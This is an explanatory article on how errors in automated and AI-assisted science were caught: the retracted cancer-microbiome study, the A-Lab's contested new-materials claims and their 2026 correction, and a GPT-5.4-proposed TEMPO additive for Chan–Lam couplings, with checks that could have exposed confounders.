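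To test how well a model could classify tumours from such tags alone, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalised values and ran the original team's machine-learning code on them. Across 32 types of cancer, the models had a median sensitivity of 94% (the share of tumours of the target type correctly recognised) and a median specificity of 90% (the share of other tumours correctly excluded). Fourteen of the 32 models did at least as well as the published ones.

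### Why cross-validation did not help

Cross-validation trains a model on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and repeats this with different splits. It exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples. Here the normalisation ran on the full dataset before any split, so the test samples already carried the tags. In the toy example, a model trained on samples 1 to 3 learns that 0.50 means A and 0.29 means B. Sample 4 has the value 0.29, so the model correctly labels it B.

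The usual remedy is to fit the normalisation on the training samples alone and then apply it to the test samples without using their labels. That would fix the toy example, because the software could no longer look up the average for sample 4's type of cancer. It would not help if the tag belonged to a hospital, because training and test samples from that hospital would share it. A harder test uses only samples from hospitals that are not in the training data, but it needs samples of each type of cancer from several hospitals.

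### The authors' defence

In February 2024, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues replied for the original team in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They pointed out that the normalisation had never used cancer type as an input. The biological variable it was meant to preserve was sample type, such as tumour, normal tissue or blood. The geneticist Gerry Tonkin-Hill had assumed that cancer type was an input in *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* (2023), and added a correction.

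Information about cancer type could still have entered the normalised data indirectly. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten cancer types, including adrenocortical carcinoma, came from a single sequencing centre. Adjusting for that centre moves all the samples of those ten types together. Tonkin-Hill simulated 200 samples in four batches, with no difference between two invented diseases. When he assigned the diseases at random, normalisation created no obvious false pattern. When he instead assigned disease B to about five in six samples in two batches and to none in the other two, the normalised samples clustered by disease. He gave the software each sample's disease label, so his simulation does not exactly reproduce what Poore and colleagues did. Gihawi and colleagues say they do not know precisely where the normalisation went wrong.

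Sepich-Poore and colleagues' best evidence came from analysing seven sequencing centres separately. Within each centre, models trained on raw counts recognised types of cancer about as well as models trained on normalised ones, and relied on similar microbes. This is a good argument that normalisation was not the only source of the signal, but it does not show that the rest was biological, because one centre received samples from many hospitals. Gihawi, Wood and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of microbial associations in human cancer*, tried to predict the type of cancer within a centre from the label of the site that had supplied the tissue, with no microbial data at all. The median AUC was 0.92. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random sample of the target cancer above a random other sample, so guessing gives 0.5.)

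Sepich-Poore and colleagues found human DNA contamination in only 583 of the 59,963 genomes in their database, about 1%. That low percentage is not very reassuring, because so many reads can match a single repeat. But their models did about as well after they removed every affected microbial genus, which suggests that the models did not depend on the contaminated genera they had identified. They probably missed some contaminated genomes, because in a smaller database from the original study, the tool they used found 114 and a more sensitive one they developed later found 229.

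The team also objected that the newer human genome did not exist in 2020. This matters for judging how careful they were, but it doesn't make the counts correct. They could also have put an older human genome in their Kraken database. Finally, they ran their critics' pipeline on the whole archive and still found differences between types of cancer, but the same objection about hospitals applies to those differences.

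Two members of that team later challenged the empty-data test. Austin and Korem (2025), in *Compositional transformations can reasonably introduce phenotype-associated values into sparse features*, showed that an empty column can become predictive without using labels. In the toy table, suppose the totals had been 1 and 2 million reads for cancer A and 3 and 5 million for cancer B. Dividing by each sample's total would then give 1.00, 0.50, 0.33 and 0.20, which separates the two cancers perfectly. Austin and Korem applied a standard transformation of this kind, which compares each microbe with the rest of its sample, to four microbes that Gihawi and colleagues had highlighted. For three of them, including the shrimp virus, the values again differed between the groups. They add that this does not validate the 2020 paper. Salzberg (2025), in *Reply to Austin and Korem*, did not object to the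 theory but called the argument a straw man, because his group had never relied on that point alone.

Austin and Korem are right that the empty-data result cannot prove that labels leaked into the data, but their explanation fits the shrimp virus less well. A transformation that uses only a sample's own reads would be unlikely to give 71 samples the same value to nine decimal places, so an adjustment to a whole group of samples seems more likely. Even if they are right about the cause, the virus is not evidence of cancer, and the model may be detecting a property that only reflects where the sample came from.

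*Nature*'s editors sent the criticisms and the replies to expert reviewers. The retraction notice says that some findings "are affected and the corresponding conclusions are no longer supported". All the authors agreed to the retraction, four months after publishing their defence. More than a dozen other studies had reused the data. *Retraction Note* reports that Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin withdrew one of these studies after an updated analysis failed to reproduce their results.

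### What each check could have caught

Laboratories that look for microbes in tumours now put blanks, which contain no tissue, through extraction and sequencing alongside the samples. *Intratumoral microbiota in cancer*, a 2026 review, notes that these controls make contamination measurable but do not eliminate it. A blank can reveal bacteria from reagents or from people handling the samples. It would have missed both faults in the 2020 paper, because it contains hardly any human DNA that could be misassigned to microbes, and the normalisation happens after sequencing.

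For the misassigned reads, the equivalent of a blank is a file of purely human reads, since every microbe the pipeline reports from it is false. Sepich-Poore and colleagues eventually ran this test on the second of their two original pipelines, and 0.003% of the human reads matched a microbe. This rate has to be scaled up to the size of a real sample. The breast cancer samples in Gihawi and colleagues' reanalysis averaged about 1.4 billion reads each, so a typical sample would contain around 40,000 false microbial reads at the same rate. The test can miss human sequences that are absent from the genome used to generate the reads.

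Tracing a model's most important features back to their raw counts takes a few minutes and would have exposed the shrimp virus. But *Streptococcus*, with hundreds of thousands of raw reads, would have passed. A further check is to see where the reads fall on the microbe's genome. In a related study of fungi in tumours, one lung sample appeared to be full of the yeast *Trichosporon asahii*. Ge and colleagues found that 99.99% of the matching reads fell on the same 80 bases, most of which were a synthetic sequence used in the sequencing process. By contrast, the 172 reads from the virus HTLV-1 that Gihawi, Wood and colleagues found in a breast cancer patient were spread along the whole viral genome. This check cannot show whether a real microbe came from the tumour or the laboratory.

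Another check is to shuffle the labels, after which the model should do no better than chance. The labels must be shuffled before normalisation. In the toy example, shuffling them afterwards makes the model fail, so the pipeline appears sound, but shuffling them first and then recalculating the averages produces another perfect classifier for the meaningless labels, however the four samples are paired. Sepich-Poore and colleagues scrambled labels and counts when they repeated the machine-learning step, and accuracy fell as expected, but this could not have revealed a tag that was already in the values.

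Even shuffling the cancer labels at the start would probably have missed the fault in this case. If the normalisation never used the type of cancer, shuffling would leave its output unchanged. Shuffling would also break the link between cancers and hospitals, so accuracy would drop. A better test shuffles labels only among samples from the same hospital and sequencing centre. If accuracy stays well above chance, the model is predicting from the batch. This test works only for recorded batches.

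The most direct test of the normalisation keeps every real label, hospital and centre but replaces all the counts with random numbers drawn in the same way for every sample. If the rest of the pipeline, run on these counts, still gives accuracy above chance, that accuracy comes from the processing. Gihawi and colleagues ran a weaker version, taking the normalised values for the empty microbes from a run that also contained microbes with real counts, which left it open to Austin and Korem's objection. The random-count test cannot detect errors made earlier in the pipeline, such as misassigned human reads, or hospital differences already present in the real counts.

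Outsiders could do this work because Poore and colleagues had published their code and their counts before and after normalisation. An overseer checking an agent's analysis needs the same files, since the final table alone would not have shown that the raw counts for the shrimp virus were zero.

### Which microbes remain

Some microbes do appear reliably in tumours. Ge and colleagues searched all 5,734 whole genomes then in the archive and found more than 1,000 reads of human papillomavirus, a known cause of cervical cancer, in 50 of 64 cervical tumours. Only one of 66 non-tumour samples from the same patients' dataset had that many reads of the main cancer-causing strain. Zhu and colleagues note that the 2020 pipeline had also detected this virus where doctors expected it. The virus was in effect a positive control, and the pipeline detected it even though most of its other counts were wrong.

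Gihawi, Wood and colleagues looked for distinct microbial communities in 8,908 patients with 22 types of cancer, using British data with much weaker batch effects. Only colorectal cancer had a reliably distinct community. Their model's predictions of colorectal cancer were right 95% of the time, compared with 45% for oral cancer and 39% for cancers of the upper digestive tract. They confirmed the colorectal result in two other collections.

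For the typical cancer in that study, the figure was just 18%, despite a respectable median AUC of 0.85. It was this low because each cancer makes up a small share of the samples. If a cancer accounts for 50 of every 1,000 samples, a model with the study's median sensitivity of 67% and specificity of 85% correctly flags about 34 samples and wrongly flags about 143, so only 19% of its positive predictions are right.

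Researchers still disagree about how much microbes matter in other tumours. *The new microbiome on the block* (2025) argues that decades of experiments support their presence in at least a limited number of tumour types. CeMM's *The tumor microbiota*, a press release on an international consensus article from 2026, goes further and calls them an important component of a tumour's surroundings, while asking for standard methods. Both positions are compatible with the failure of the 2020 signatures, because bacteria could affect how a tumour grows or responds to treatment even if each cancer type doesn't have a distinctive mixture of them.

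## The A-Lab's new materials and the correction of 2026

The raw counts in the cancer study showed that the shrimp virus was absent, but raw data cannot always settle a dispute, because two different materials can give nearly the same measurement. This was the main problem at the A-Lab, the robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that in 17 days the lab had made 41 of the 58 new inorganic compounds it attempted. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that none of the 41 was new and that the lab had misidentified most of them. *Nature* published a correction in January 2026.

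### How the lab chose and made its compounds

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of crystal structures and their computed energies. The team considered only compounds missing from the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database, the standard collection of known structures. Each also had to be stable against breaking down into other compounds, or within 0.01 electronvolts per atom of being stable. Removing compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a text-mined collection of more than 24,000 papers left 432 candidates. Calculations suggested that 146 of them would survive in air, and the ingredients for 58 of those were readily available.

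For each target, software trained on published recipes suggested up to five sets of ingredients, mostly borrowed from recipes for similar compounds. The robots heated each mixture for several hours, ground up the product and scanned it for eight minutes. If the software estimated that the target made up more than half of the product, the lab stopped working on that compound. Otherwise, a second program used data on which intermediate compounds had formed to propose ingredients that would avoid the unhelpful ones. The lab ran 355 recipes in all, and 37% produced their target.

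The second program could work well. The first recipes for CaFe2P2O9, a calcium iron phosphate, formed intermediates that would release only 0.008 electronvolts per atom on turning into the target, too little to drive the reaction. The program then found a route through an intermediate that would release 0.077 electronvolts per atom. The product was 75% target, according to the supplement to the corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. But the program relies on products being identified correctly. If the software wrongly reports a success, the lab stops trying to make that compound, so no later experiment is likely to expose the mistake.

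### How powder diffraction works

A crystal consists of regularly spaced layers of atoms, which reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles. A powder contains tiny crystals facing in every direction, so a scan across the angles shows a series of peaks. For layers a distance *d* apart and X-rays of wavelength λ, a peak can appear where

λ = 2*d* sin θ

with the detector at an angle of 2θ from the original beam. For example, X-rays from a copper source have a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), so layers 4.20 ångströms apart can give a peak at 21.1°. The positions of the peaks reveal the size and shape of the crystal's repeating unit, while their heights depend on which atoms sit where.

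The A-Lab analysed each pattern in two stages. First, a neural network compared it with simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing the same elements. The software ran 100 versions of the network, each with half of its connections switched off at random, and took the most common answer. Its confidence in that answer was the share of versions that gave it.

Another program then carried out Rietveld refinement. This method calculates the pattern that a proposed structure, or a mixture of several, should produce, and adjusts details such as the proportions and the layer spacing until the calculated pattern fits the data as closely as possible. The usual measure of the remaining misfit is

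*R* = √[ Σ*w*(observed − calculated)² / Σ*w*(observed)² ]

where the sums run over all the measured angles and *w* gives more weight to the more precise readings. The program had learned to do this by trial and error on eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide. Its reward came from lowering *R* in as few steps as possible.

A low *R* means that a structure fits the data, but a different structure may fit equally well. *R* can also be low when the structure gets an important feature wrong. Suppose a pattern has ten peaks of height 100. A proposed structure predicts all ten perfectly, plus an eleventh peak of height 5 that is missing from the data. With equal weights, *R* is only 1.6%. A second structure that predicts only the ten observed peaks, but gets every height wrong by 10%, has an *R* of 10%. The first structure looks much better, even though the missing peak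 may be enough to rule it out.

### Ordered and disordered atoms

Many of the targets contained two metals that can occupy the same kind of site in a crystal. In an ordered compound, each metal occupies its own sites, while in a disordered one the two metals share the sites at random. Disorder is common in real materials but difficult to calculate, and the Materials Project contains only ordered structures. A compound that chemists already knew in its disordered form could therefore appear in the database as a new, ordered one.

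Whether X-rays can distinguish the two forms depends on the metals. The predicted crystal of Mg3NiO4 consists of small cubes with nickel at the corners and magnesium at the centres of the faces. At 21.1°, the waves from the oxygen atoms cancel out, and the waves from half of the metal sites oppose those from the other half. Each cube contains one corner site and three face sites, so the strength of the combined wave is

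corner + face − 2 × face = corner − face

Each atom scatters X-rays roughly in proportion to its number of electrons. The nickel ion has 26 electrons and the magnesium ion has 10, and this difference of 16 produces a clear peak when the metals are ordered. If they are disordered, every site has the same number of electrons on average, and the peak disappears.

The A-Lab's diffraction pattern had no peak at 21.1°. The cubic unit cell was the size expected for a mixed oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. Leeman and colleagues concluded that the lab had made a disordered magnesium nickel oxide, a type of material chemists have studied for many years.

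In the target Sn2Sb2Pb4O13, the tin and antimony ions have 46 electrons each, so exchanging them barely changes the X-ray diffraction pattern. Leeman and colleagues calculated the patterns of the ordered target and of a disordered compound reported in 1986, and found them almost identical. The hidden confounder is the arrangement of the metals. Nearly the whole pattern comes from the framework that the two compounds share, so even a perfect analysis of the A-Lab's scan could not have shown which one was in the sample.

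### The critique and its limits

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, criticised the A-Lab's analysis on X soon after the paper appeared. Chemistry World (2024) reports that Leslie Schoop of Princeton then contacted him about a more complete analysis. They and their colleagues examined the 41 compounds and two more that the A-Lab's staff had obtained by reheating samples themselves. The A-Lab team had rated 36 of the 43 as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product. The table gives the critics' count of errors among the 36, and some compounds had more than one error.

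| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| Fit too poor to support the identification | 18 |
| Structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence of order, although a disordered version is known | 24 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

Of the 43, the critics found only CaFe2P2O9 free of significant problems. They accepted that the lab had probably made two other targets as predicted, but other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

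Ba2ZrSnO6 shows how a poor fit can hide what is in a sample. The A-Lab's fit left several large peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two of the starting materials and two known compounds, which made up 44% and 21% of the sample by weight.

The critics had to recover the measurements from published graphs, and they do not regard their own fits as final. They argue that if known compounds can explain a pattern, there is no reason to infer a new one. This is a good reason to reject a claim of discovery, but it doesn't show that the target was absent. If ordered and disordered MgTi2NiO6 give nearly the same pattern, the scan can neither confirm nor rule out the ordered form. The critics acknowledge this for MgTi2NiO6, but their overall conclusion, that the A-Lab did not make the vast majority of its targets, is stronger than the data support for compounds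 of this kind.

Human judgement contributed to the second error in the table. When the automated fit was poor, the A-Lab team analysed the pattern by hand. If they suspected disorder, they fitted a disordered version of the target and still counted a success as long as the composition and crystal structure were the same. In most of these cases the disordered version was already known. The team disclosed this rule, but it allowed a result that contradicted the predicted order to count as a successful prediction.

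### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*, he presented new evidence that the products contained the right ingredients. He agreed that a human could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Neither point addresses disorder, because the ordered and disordered versions contain the same elements in the same proportions, and a better refinement cannot separate two structures with the same diffraction pattern.

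Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal *Author Correction* two years later. They dropped Zn2Cr3FeO8 from the original 41 successes because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. They reanalysed the diffraction patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the remaining 40. The other four were inconclusive from X-ray diffraction alone, so the team no longer counted them as successes. Reviewers assessed the new analysis. The corrected success rate is 36 out of 57, or 63%, down from 71%. The team also explained that "novel" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science, and changed "novel materials" in the paper's title to "inorganic materials".

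The correction settles the argument about novelty in the critics' favour. Besides the failures, the corrected supplement covers 42 compounds, made up of the 40 and the two that needed human help. For 38 of these, it lists published reports of the same or a closely related material, often a disordered one. The correction also addresses part of the complaint about poor fits, since people have now checked the patterns that the software analysed.

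The notice does not mention whether the metals were ordered. Under the original rule, a disordered product with the right composition and structure counts as a success. If the team applied the same rule again, the A-Lab could have been right about 36 compounds without making the ordered version of most of them. The team and its critics may then agree about what many of the samples contained and disagree only about whether to call it the target. The distinction matters in practice because order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. For a compound like Ba2ZrSnO6, however, the critics dispute what was in the sample, and no definition of success can resolve that.

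### Which checks could have separated the explanations

The best second measurement depends on the rival explanation. These are five examples from the critique.

| Target | Rival explanation | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Zn3Ni4(SbO6)2 | Known disordered version | A strong peak at 17.9° if ordered, within the range of the scan |
| MgV4Cu3O14 | Known disordered version | A peak at 9.3° if ordered, just below the 10° where the scan began |
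| CaNi(PO3)4 | Nickel phosphate without calcium | Measuring which elements each grain contains |
| MgTi2NiO6 | Known disordered version | Very careful measurement of the peak heights |
| Sn2Sb2Pb4O13 | Known disordered version | A method other than X-ray powder diffraction |

The first two checks take almost no effort. Software can calculate the diffraction patterns of both versions and look for the peak that distinguishes them. For MgV4Cu3O14, the diffractometer only has to start its scan at a lower angle.

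It is also practical to measure the elements grain by grain, using an electron microscope with an X-ray detector. This is more useful than measuring the average composition of the whole sample, because a mixture of unreacted ingredients can have the same average as the target. The A-Lab team used this method on a failed target, CaCr2P2O9, and found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of the expected 0.66, which suggested that some of the phosphorus had evaporated in the furnace. Ceder (2024) describes a later version of the A-Lab that automates both electron microscopy and diffraction and takes 10 to 20 hours to make and characterise a compound.

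Order is harder to establish when the metals scatter X-rays similarly. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei, so they can distinguish some metals with similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues cite a study that used neutrons to detect partial ordering of nickel and cobalt in a related phosphate. But neutron diffraction requires a reactor or a large accelerator, so a lab making two compounds a day could use it only for a few important claims. Single-crystal X-ray diffraction is another option, but it requires growing a suitable crystal first.

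A confidence threshold would have helped less. The network's confidence measures how often versions of the same model give the same answer, and they all choose from the same list of candidates. If the disordered compound is missing from that list, all 100 versions can return the ordered one. A limit on *R* would have helped more, since it could have stopped many of the 18 successes with very poor fits. But in the critics' compound-by-compound list, another 16 had no such problem and still lacked evidence of order. An agent can also report no value, which would have been the right output for the four inconclusive compounds.

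A specialist looking at each pattern could have caught both kinds of error. Susan Latturner, a solid-state chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World that many of the A-Lab's different products had identical patterns, a warning sign that anyone comparing them could notice. She thinks a knowledgeable human will have to analyse the data until AI systems can handle metals that share sites. If each of the 41 claimed compounds took half a day, the check would take about 20 working days, longer than the experiments. Leeman and colleagues warn that a robotic lab may be no faster than a traditional one if people have to do the analysis. Checking only the claimed successes, rather than all 355 recipes, reduces the work. However, the A-Lab's staff examined some patterns by hand, so a human check also needs a clear rule for what counts as a failure.

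### Overseeing a faster laboratory

da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight as AI lands in labs*, use the A-Lab to argue that automation makes human oversight both more important and more difficult. They draw on *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by Lisanne Bainbridge. When machines take over routine work, people have to watch for rare, serious failures, and they gradually lose the skills they need to deal with them. In a self-driving lab, young scientists may never do enough experiments by hand to learn when an automated result looks wrong.

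The number of results is also a problem. Submissions to ChemRxiv, a server for chemistry papers not yet peer reviewed, rose from about 1,200 in 2018 to more than 9,600 in 2024. The A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American.

The A-Lab case supports the concern about speed more than the concern about lost skills. The lab's staff were experienced materials scientists who knew about disorder and described how they had handled it. But much depended on a few outside specialists with long experience of analysing such patterns by hand. If fewer people acquire that experience, mistakes like these could last longer.

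da Silva and colleagues also blame the opacity of AI systems, which is less convincing here. The critics found the problems in the published patterns and structure files, without having to know how the neural network reached its answers. They would have had an easier time with the original measurements in a form that a computer could read.

One of their proposals would have addressed the A-Lab's problem more directly. They want labs to register their models, training data and validation protocols before starting important AI-driven projects, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. For each target, the A-Lab team could have listed the known compounds that might form instead, including disordered versions, and calculated where the patterns should differ. They could have decided in advance which missing peak would count as a failure. If no peak could separate the target from a known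 compound, the team would have learned before heating the powders that they needed another measurement.

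## An AI chemist's confirmed effect without a confirmed mechanism

The A-Lab's critics disputed what was in its samples. In a more recent case, chemists have good evidence that an additive proposed by an AI model increases the amount of the intended product, but they don't know why. *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes the work, which OpenAI did with the chemistry company Molecule.one. The language model GPT-5.4 proposed the experiments, and Molecule.one's AI system, Maria, ran them in its own robotic laboratory.

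The reaction is the Chan–Lam coupling, which uses copper to attach a nitrogen atom to a carbon ring. As in the Suzuki reaction, the ring starts out with a boron group, in a compound called a boronic acid. Forming each new bond leaves the copper in a reduced form, copper(I), and an oxidant, usually oxygen from the air, has to turn it back into copper(II) before it can work again. Some of the boronic acid also reacts with oxidants and turns into a phenol, a side reaction called oxidative deboronation.

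The nitrogen came from primary sulfonamides, a group common in medicines. They react slowly, and Gandhi, Brown and colleagues (2025) found that results depend heavily on the exact pair of reactants. The additive was TEMPO, a stable free radical that acts as a mild oxidant. In early Chan–Lam work, it only occasionally did better than oxygen.

### The screen

In *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues report 10,080 reactions in two cycles. They paired each of 12 sulfonamides with each of 8 boronic acids and tried all 96 pairs under 53 sets of conditions in the first cycle and 52 in the second.

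The first cycle compared ten oxidants. With TEMPO and 10 mol% copper, the mean estimated yield was 19.6%, compared with 12.2% with no added oxidant. Most of the other oxidants lowered the yield or made no significant difference. The second cycle varied the doses, and the best recipe used 20 mol% copper and two equivalents of TEMPO (two molecules per molecule of sulfonamide). It raised the mean yield from 16.6% to 25.2%, and the number of pairs with yields above 30% rose from 15 to 36 out of 96.

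An overseer should check what else differed between the reactions with and without TEMPO. The condition tables in the supporting information show no other differences in the second cycle, where the copper, base, solvent, temperature and time were the same. In the first cycle, the control used a different base and main solvent, because the team had picked the best 10 mol% copper recipe for each oxidant option, including no oxidant. The team had also run the TEMPO recipe without TEMPO. By the selection rule, that reaction did no better than the reported control, so the mismatch probably didn't exaggerate the gain in yield. But the mismatch weakens the first cycle's evidence about side reactions, because the base and solvent can also affect how fast boronic acids break down.

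In the second cycle, yields also generally rose with the dose of TEMPO, while extra copper alone helped much less. A single lucky result among 52 recipes would not normally come with a trend like this.

### What people decided

OpenAI calls the work near-autonomous. Scientists wrote the prompts, GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of proposals, and chemists chose four of the highest-ranked for the laboratory. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, an edited summary of the model's reasoning, shows that chemists had intervened twice earlier, first telling the model to keep its ingredients and explore different conditions, and later to keep its plan and polish the details. In *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026), Molecule.one's chief executive, Piotr Byrski, says that people also gave the final go-ahead,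 repeated reactions by hand and wrote the manuscript.

The largest human correction removed a confounder. GPT-5.4's final plan used a mixture of water and dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) as the solvent for every reaction in the first cycle, which compared the oxidants. The chemists replaced the DMSO because they feared it could react with the stronger oxidants. If it had used up those oxidants but not TEMPO, TEMPO could have looked uniquely effective only because the others were gone. GPT-5.4 had dropped hydrogen peroxide partly because peroxide oxidises DMSO, but it had kept the solvent and several other strong oxidants.

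Stan Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the model doubted TEMPO would help and included it as an uncertain "mechanistic probe". He thinks the model would probably have left it out if fewer experiments had been available.

### Confounders on a 96-well plate

The robots ran the reactions at volumes below 30 microlitres in plastic plates with 96 small wells, a format that has its own confounders.

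| Confounder | Layout or control that addresses it | What the team reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wells at the edge heat and dry differently from those in the middle | Random positions, or the same pair in the same well on every plate | No plate map |
| One plate differs from the next in heating, sealing or age of solutions | The same standard reaction on every plate, and repeats on different plates | No standard reaction or repeat-to-repeat error |
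| Solvent evaporates and concentrates the ingredients | Tight seals, solvents with high boiling points, weighing plates before and after | Foil seals, and high-boiling solvents in the main comparison |
| Liquid moves between wells by splashing or on pipettes | Fresh tips, and wells that lack one ingredient next to productive ones | No such blank wells |
| The additive interferes with the yield measurement | A known amount of product measured with and without the additive, or a second method | A slower second separation for the key reactions, and a different method on four hand-run pairs |

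With 96 pairs and 96 wells, the obvious layout puts one recipe on each plate. If every pair keeps its own well, the effect of position largely cancels when the lab compares recipes, but any difference between plates then looks like a difference between recipes. TEMPO's success in both cycles makes one bad plate an unlikely explanation, though a plate map would allow a proper check. Material moving between wells is less worrying in this layout because neighbouring wells make different products, most of which a mass spectrometer can tell apart.

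To measure yield, the robot added a fixed amount of caffeine after each reaction, and the software compared how much light the product and the caffeine absorbed. The ratio doesn't depend on how much solvent is left, so evaporation cannot distort the measurement, although it can still change the reaction. The team converted the ratio into a yield using a computer prediction of how strongly each product absorbs light, and it keeps the details of that prediction confidential. If the prediction for a product is 20% too high or too low, the error changes the yields with and without TEMPO by the same factor, so it cannot create a relative gain, but it can change how many reactions pass 30%.

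Overlap between TEMPO and a product would be more serious, because it would affect only the treated wells. The team reanalysed the optimised reactions and their controls with a separation that took nearly twice as long, and reached the same conclusions. GPT-5.4's plan also included destroying leftover oxidant with sulfite or thiosulfate before the measurement, but the published procedure mentions only EDTA, which binds copper.

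Oxygen is another possible confounder. The lab began filling the plates under argon and then sealed them in ordinary air, so the controls depended on whatever oxygen was in the well. Each well had room for at least 190 microlitres of gas, because the robot later added that much liquid. That volume of air contains about 1.6 micromoles of oxygen, and each oxygen molecule can support two couplings, so it is about six times what the 0.52 micromoles of boronic acid would need. The controls therefore had enough oxygen if air had replaced the argon. If the wells still held mostly argon, TEMPO was compared with controls that were short of oxygen.

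Outsiders would need the well-by-well results to look for most of these problems. Byrski told Buntz there is no current plan to release those results.

### Repeating the reactions by hand

Chemists repeated 14 pairs in stirred glass vials, at almost 190 times the volume and three times the concentration. TEMPO gave more product in 11 pairs, and more than twice as much in eight. If TEMPO had no effect and the yield in each pair was equally likely to rise or fall, it would rise in 11 or more pairs only about 3% of the time. The size of the gains makes chance an even less likely explanation.

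The 14 pairs came from two different tests. The team chose four of them because they had already done well with TEMPO in the screen, and used 40 mol% copper without TEMPO but 10 mol% with it. This compares the best recipe of each kind, so it cannot isolate the effect of TEMPO. Yields measured by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which doesn't rely on absorbed light, rose in three pairs, from 10% to 33%, 27% to 59% and 36% to 99%, and fell from 49% to 42% in the fourth.

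The remaining ten pairs are better evidence because they all used 20 mol% copper and nine of the ten boronic acids were new to the project. TEMPO helped all seven of the electron-poor boronic acids but only one of the three electron-rich ones. In one of the failures, the amount of product fell by about three quarters. The evidence therefore supports only the narrower claim that TEMPO usually improves this coupling under these conditions, most reliably with electron-poor boronic acids.

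The results table for these ten pairs lists two equivalents of TEMPO, but the written procedure lists 35.2 milligrams, which is one equivalent. Another laboratory trying to repeat the work would not know which amount to use.

Moving to glass vials removes confounders specific to the plates, such as edge wells, foil seals and robotic pipetting, but not those the two set-ups share. The same company did both sets of experiments with the same type of analysis, and the team doesn't say whether the chemists opened new bottles of reagent. An active impurity in the TEMPO would have carried over from the plates to the vials, as palladium did with the amine. An impurity is a less likely explanation, though, because a related compound, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked about as well in the screen.

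The vial experiments don't settle the oxygen question either, because reactions without TEMPO may have been short of oxygen there too. Each vial had a needle through its cap to let in air. Judging by volume, a 10-millilitre vial with 5.4 millilitres of liquid starts with enough oxygen to couple only about a third of the sulfonamide, and the remaining oxygen has to come in through the needle. OpenAI lists replication by independent laboratories as a next step.

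### Why TEMPO might work

To support a claim that X affects Y, a lab has to change X alone, measure Y reliably and get the same difference again. A mechanism claim adds a step, M, through which X is supposed to act. The lab then also has to show that X changes M, and that X loses its effect on Y when M is held constant. It also helps to change M in some other way and see whether Y responds.

Rzymkowski and colleagues suggest that TEMPO may work by suppressing the breakdown of the boronic acid (deboronation), and say that this needs further study. At 20 mol% copper, two equivalents of TEMPO reduced deboronation from 37.3% to 30.2%. But deboronation would also fall if TEMPO only made the coupling faster, because a boronic acid molecule that has coupled can no longer break down. The yield rose by nearly nine percentage points while deboronation fell by seven, which fits either explanation.

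The preprint and GPT-5.4's reasoning raise several other possibilities. The table pairs them with experiments that could separate them.

| Rival explanations | Experiment | What would separate them |
|---|---|---|
| TEMPO protects the boronic acid, or it speeds up the coupling | Heat the boronic acid with copper and base but no sulfonamide | Only protection would still reduce the phenol |
| TEMPO turns copper(I) back into copper(II), or it helps the bond to form | Use so much copper(II) that none has to be reused, under argon | A gain that remains cannot come from reusing copper |
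| TEMPO acts as an oxidant, or it binds to copper and changes how it reacts | Time how fast copper(I) becomes copper(II) with TEMPO and its relatives | If oxidation explains the gain, additives that oxidise copper faster should give better yields |
| TEMPO has a special effect, or it makes up for a shortage of oxygen | Repeat with and without TEMPO under pure oxygen, with fast stirring | The gain should shrink if oxygen was short |

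Chemists have used similar experiments on related reactions. *Mechanism of Cu-Catalyzed Iododeboronation* reports that 10 mol% of a copper complex gave a 6% yield, while a full equivalent under inert gas gave 51%. The complex could carry out the reaction but could not return to its active form. In *A combined experimental and computational study of ligand-controlled Chan-Lam coupling of sulfenamides*, leaving out oxygen cut the yield from 87% to 8%, close to the 5% possible if each copper atom were used only once. By the same calculation, 20 mol% copper could give a 10% yield in the TEMPO reaction without oxygen or TEMPO. A much higher yield with TEMPO under argon would show that TEMPO can replace oxygen.

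The team did run two controls of this kind. A non-radical molecule similar in shape to TEMPO gave much poorer yields, so bulk alone does not explain the effect. The radical 4-oxo-TEMPO, from the same family as TEMPO, also gave much poorer yields, so belonging to that family is not enough. The rate measurements in the table could show whether the difference lies in how fast each radical oxidises copper.

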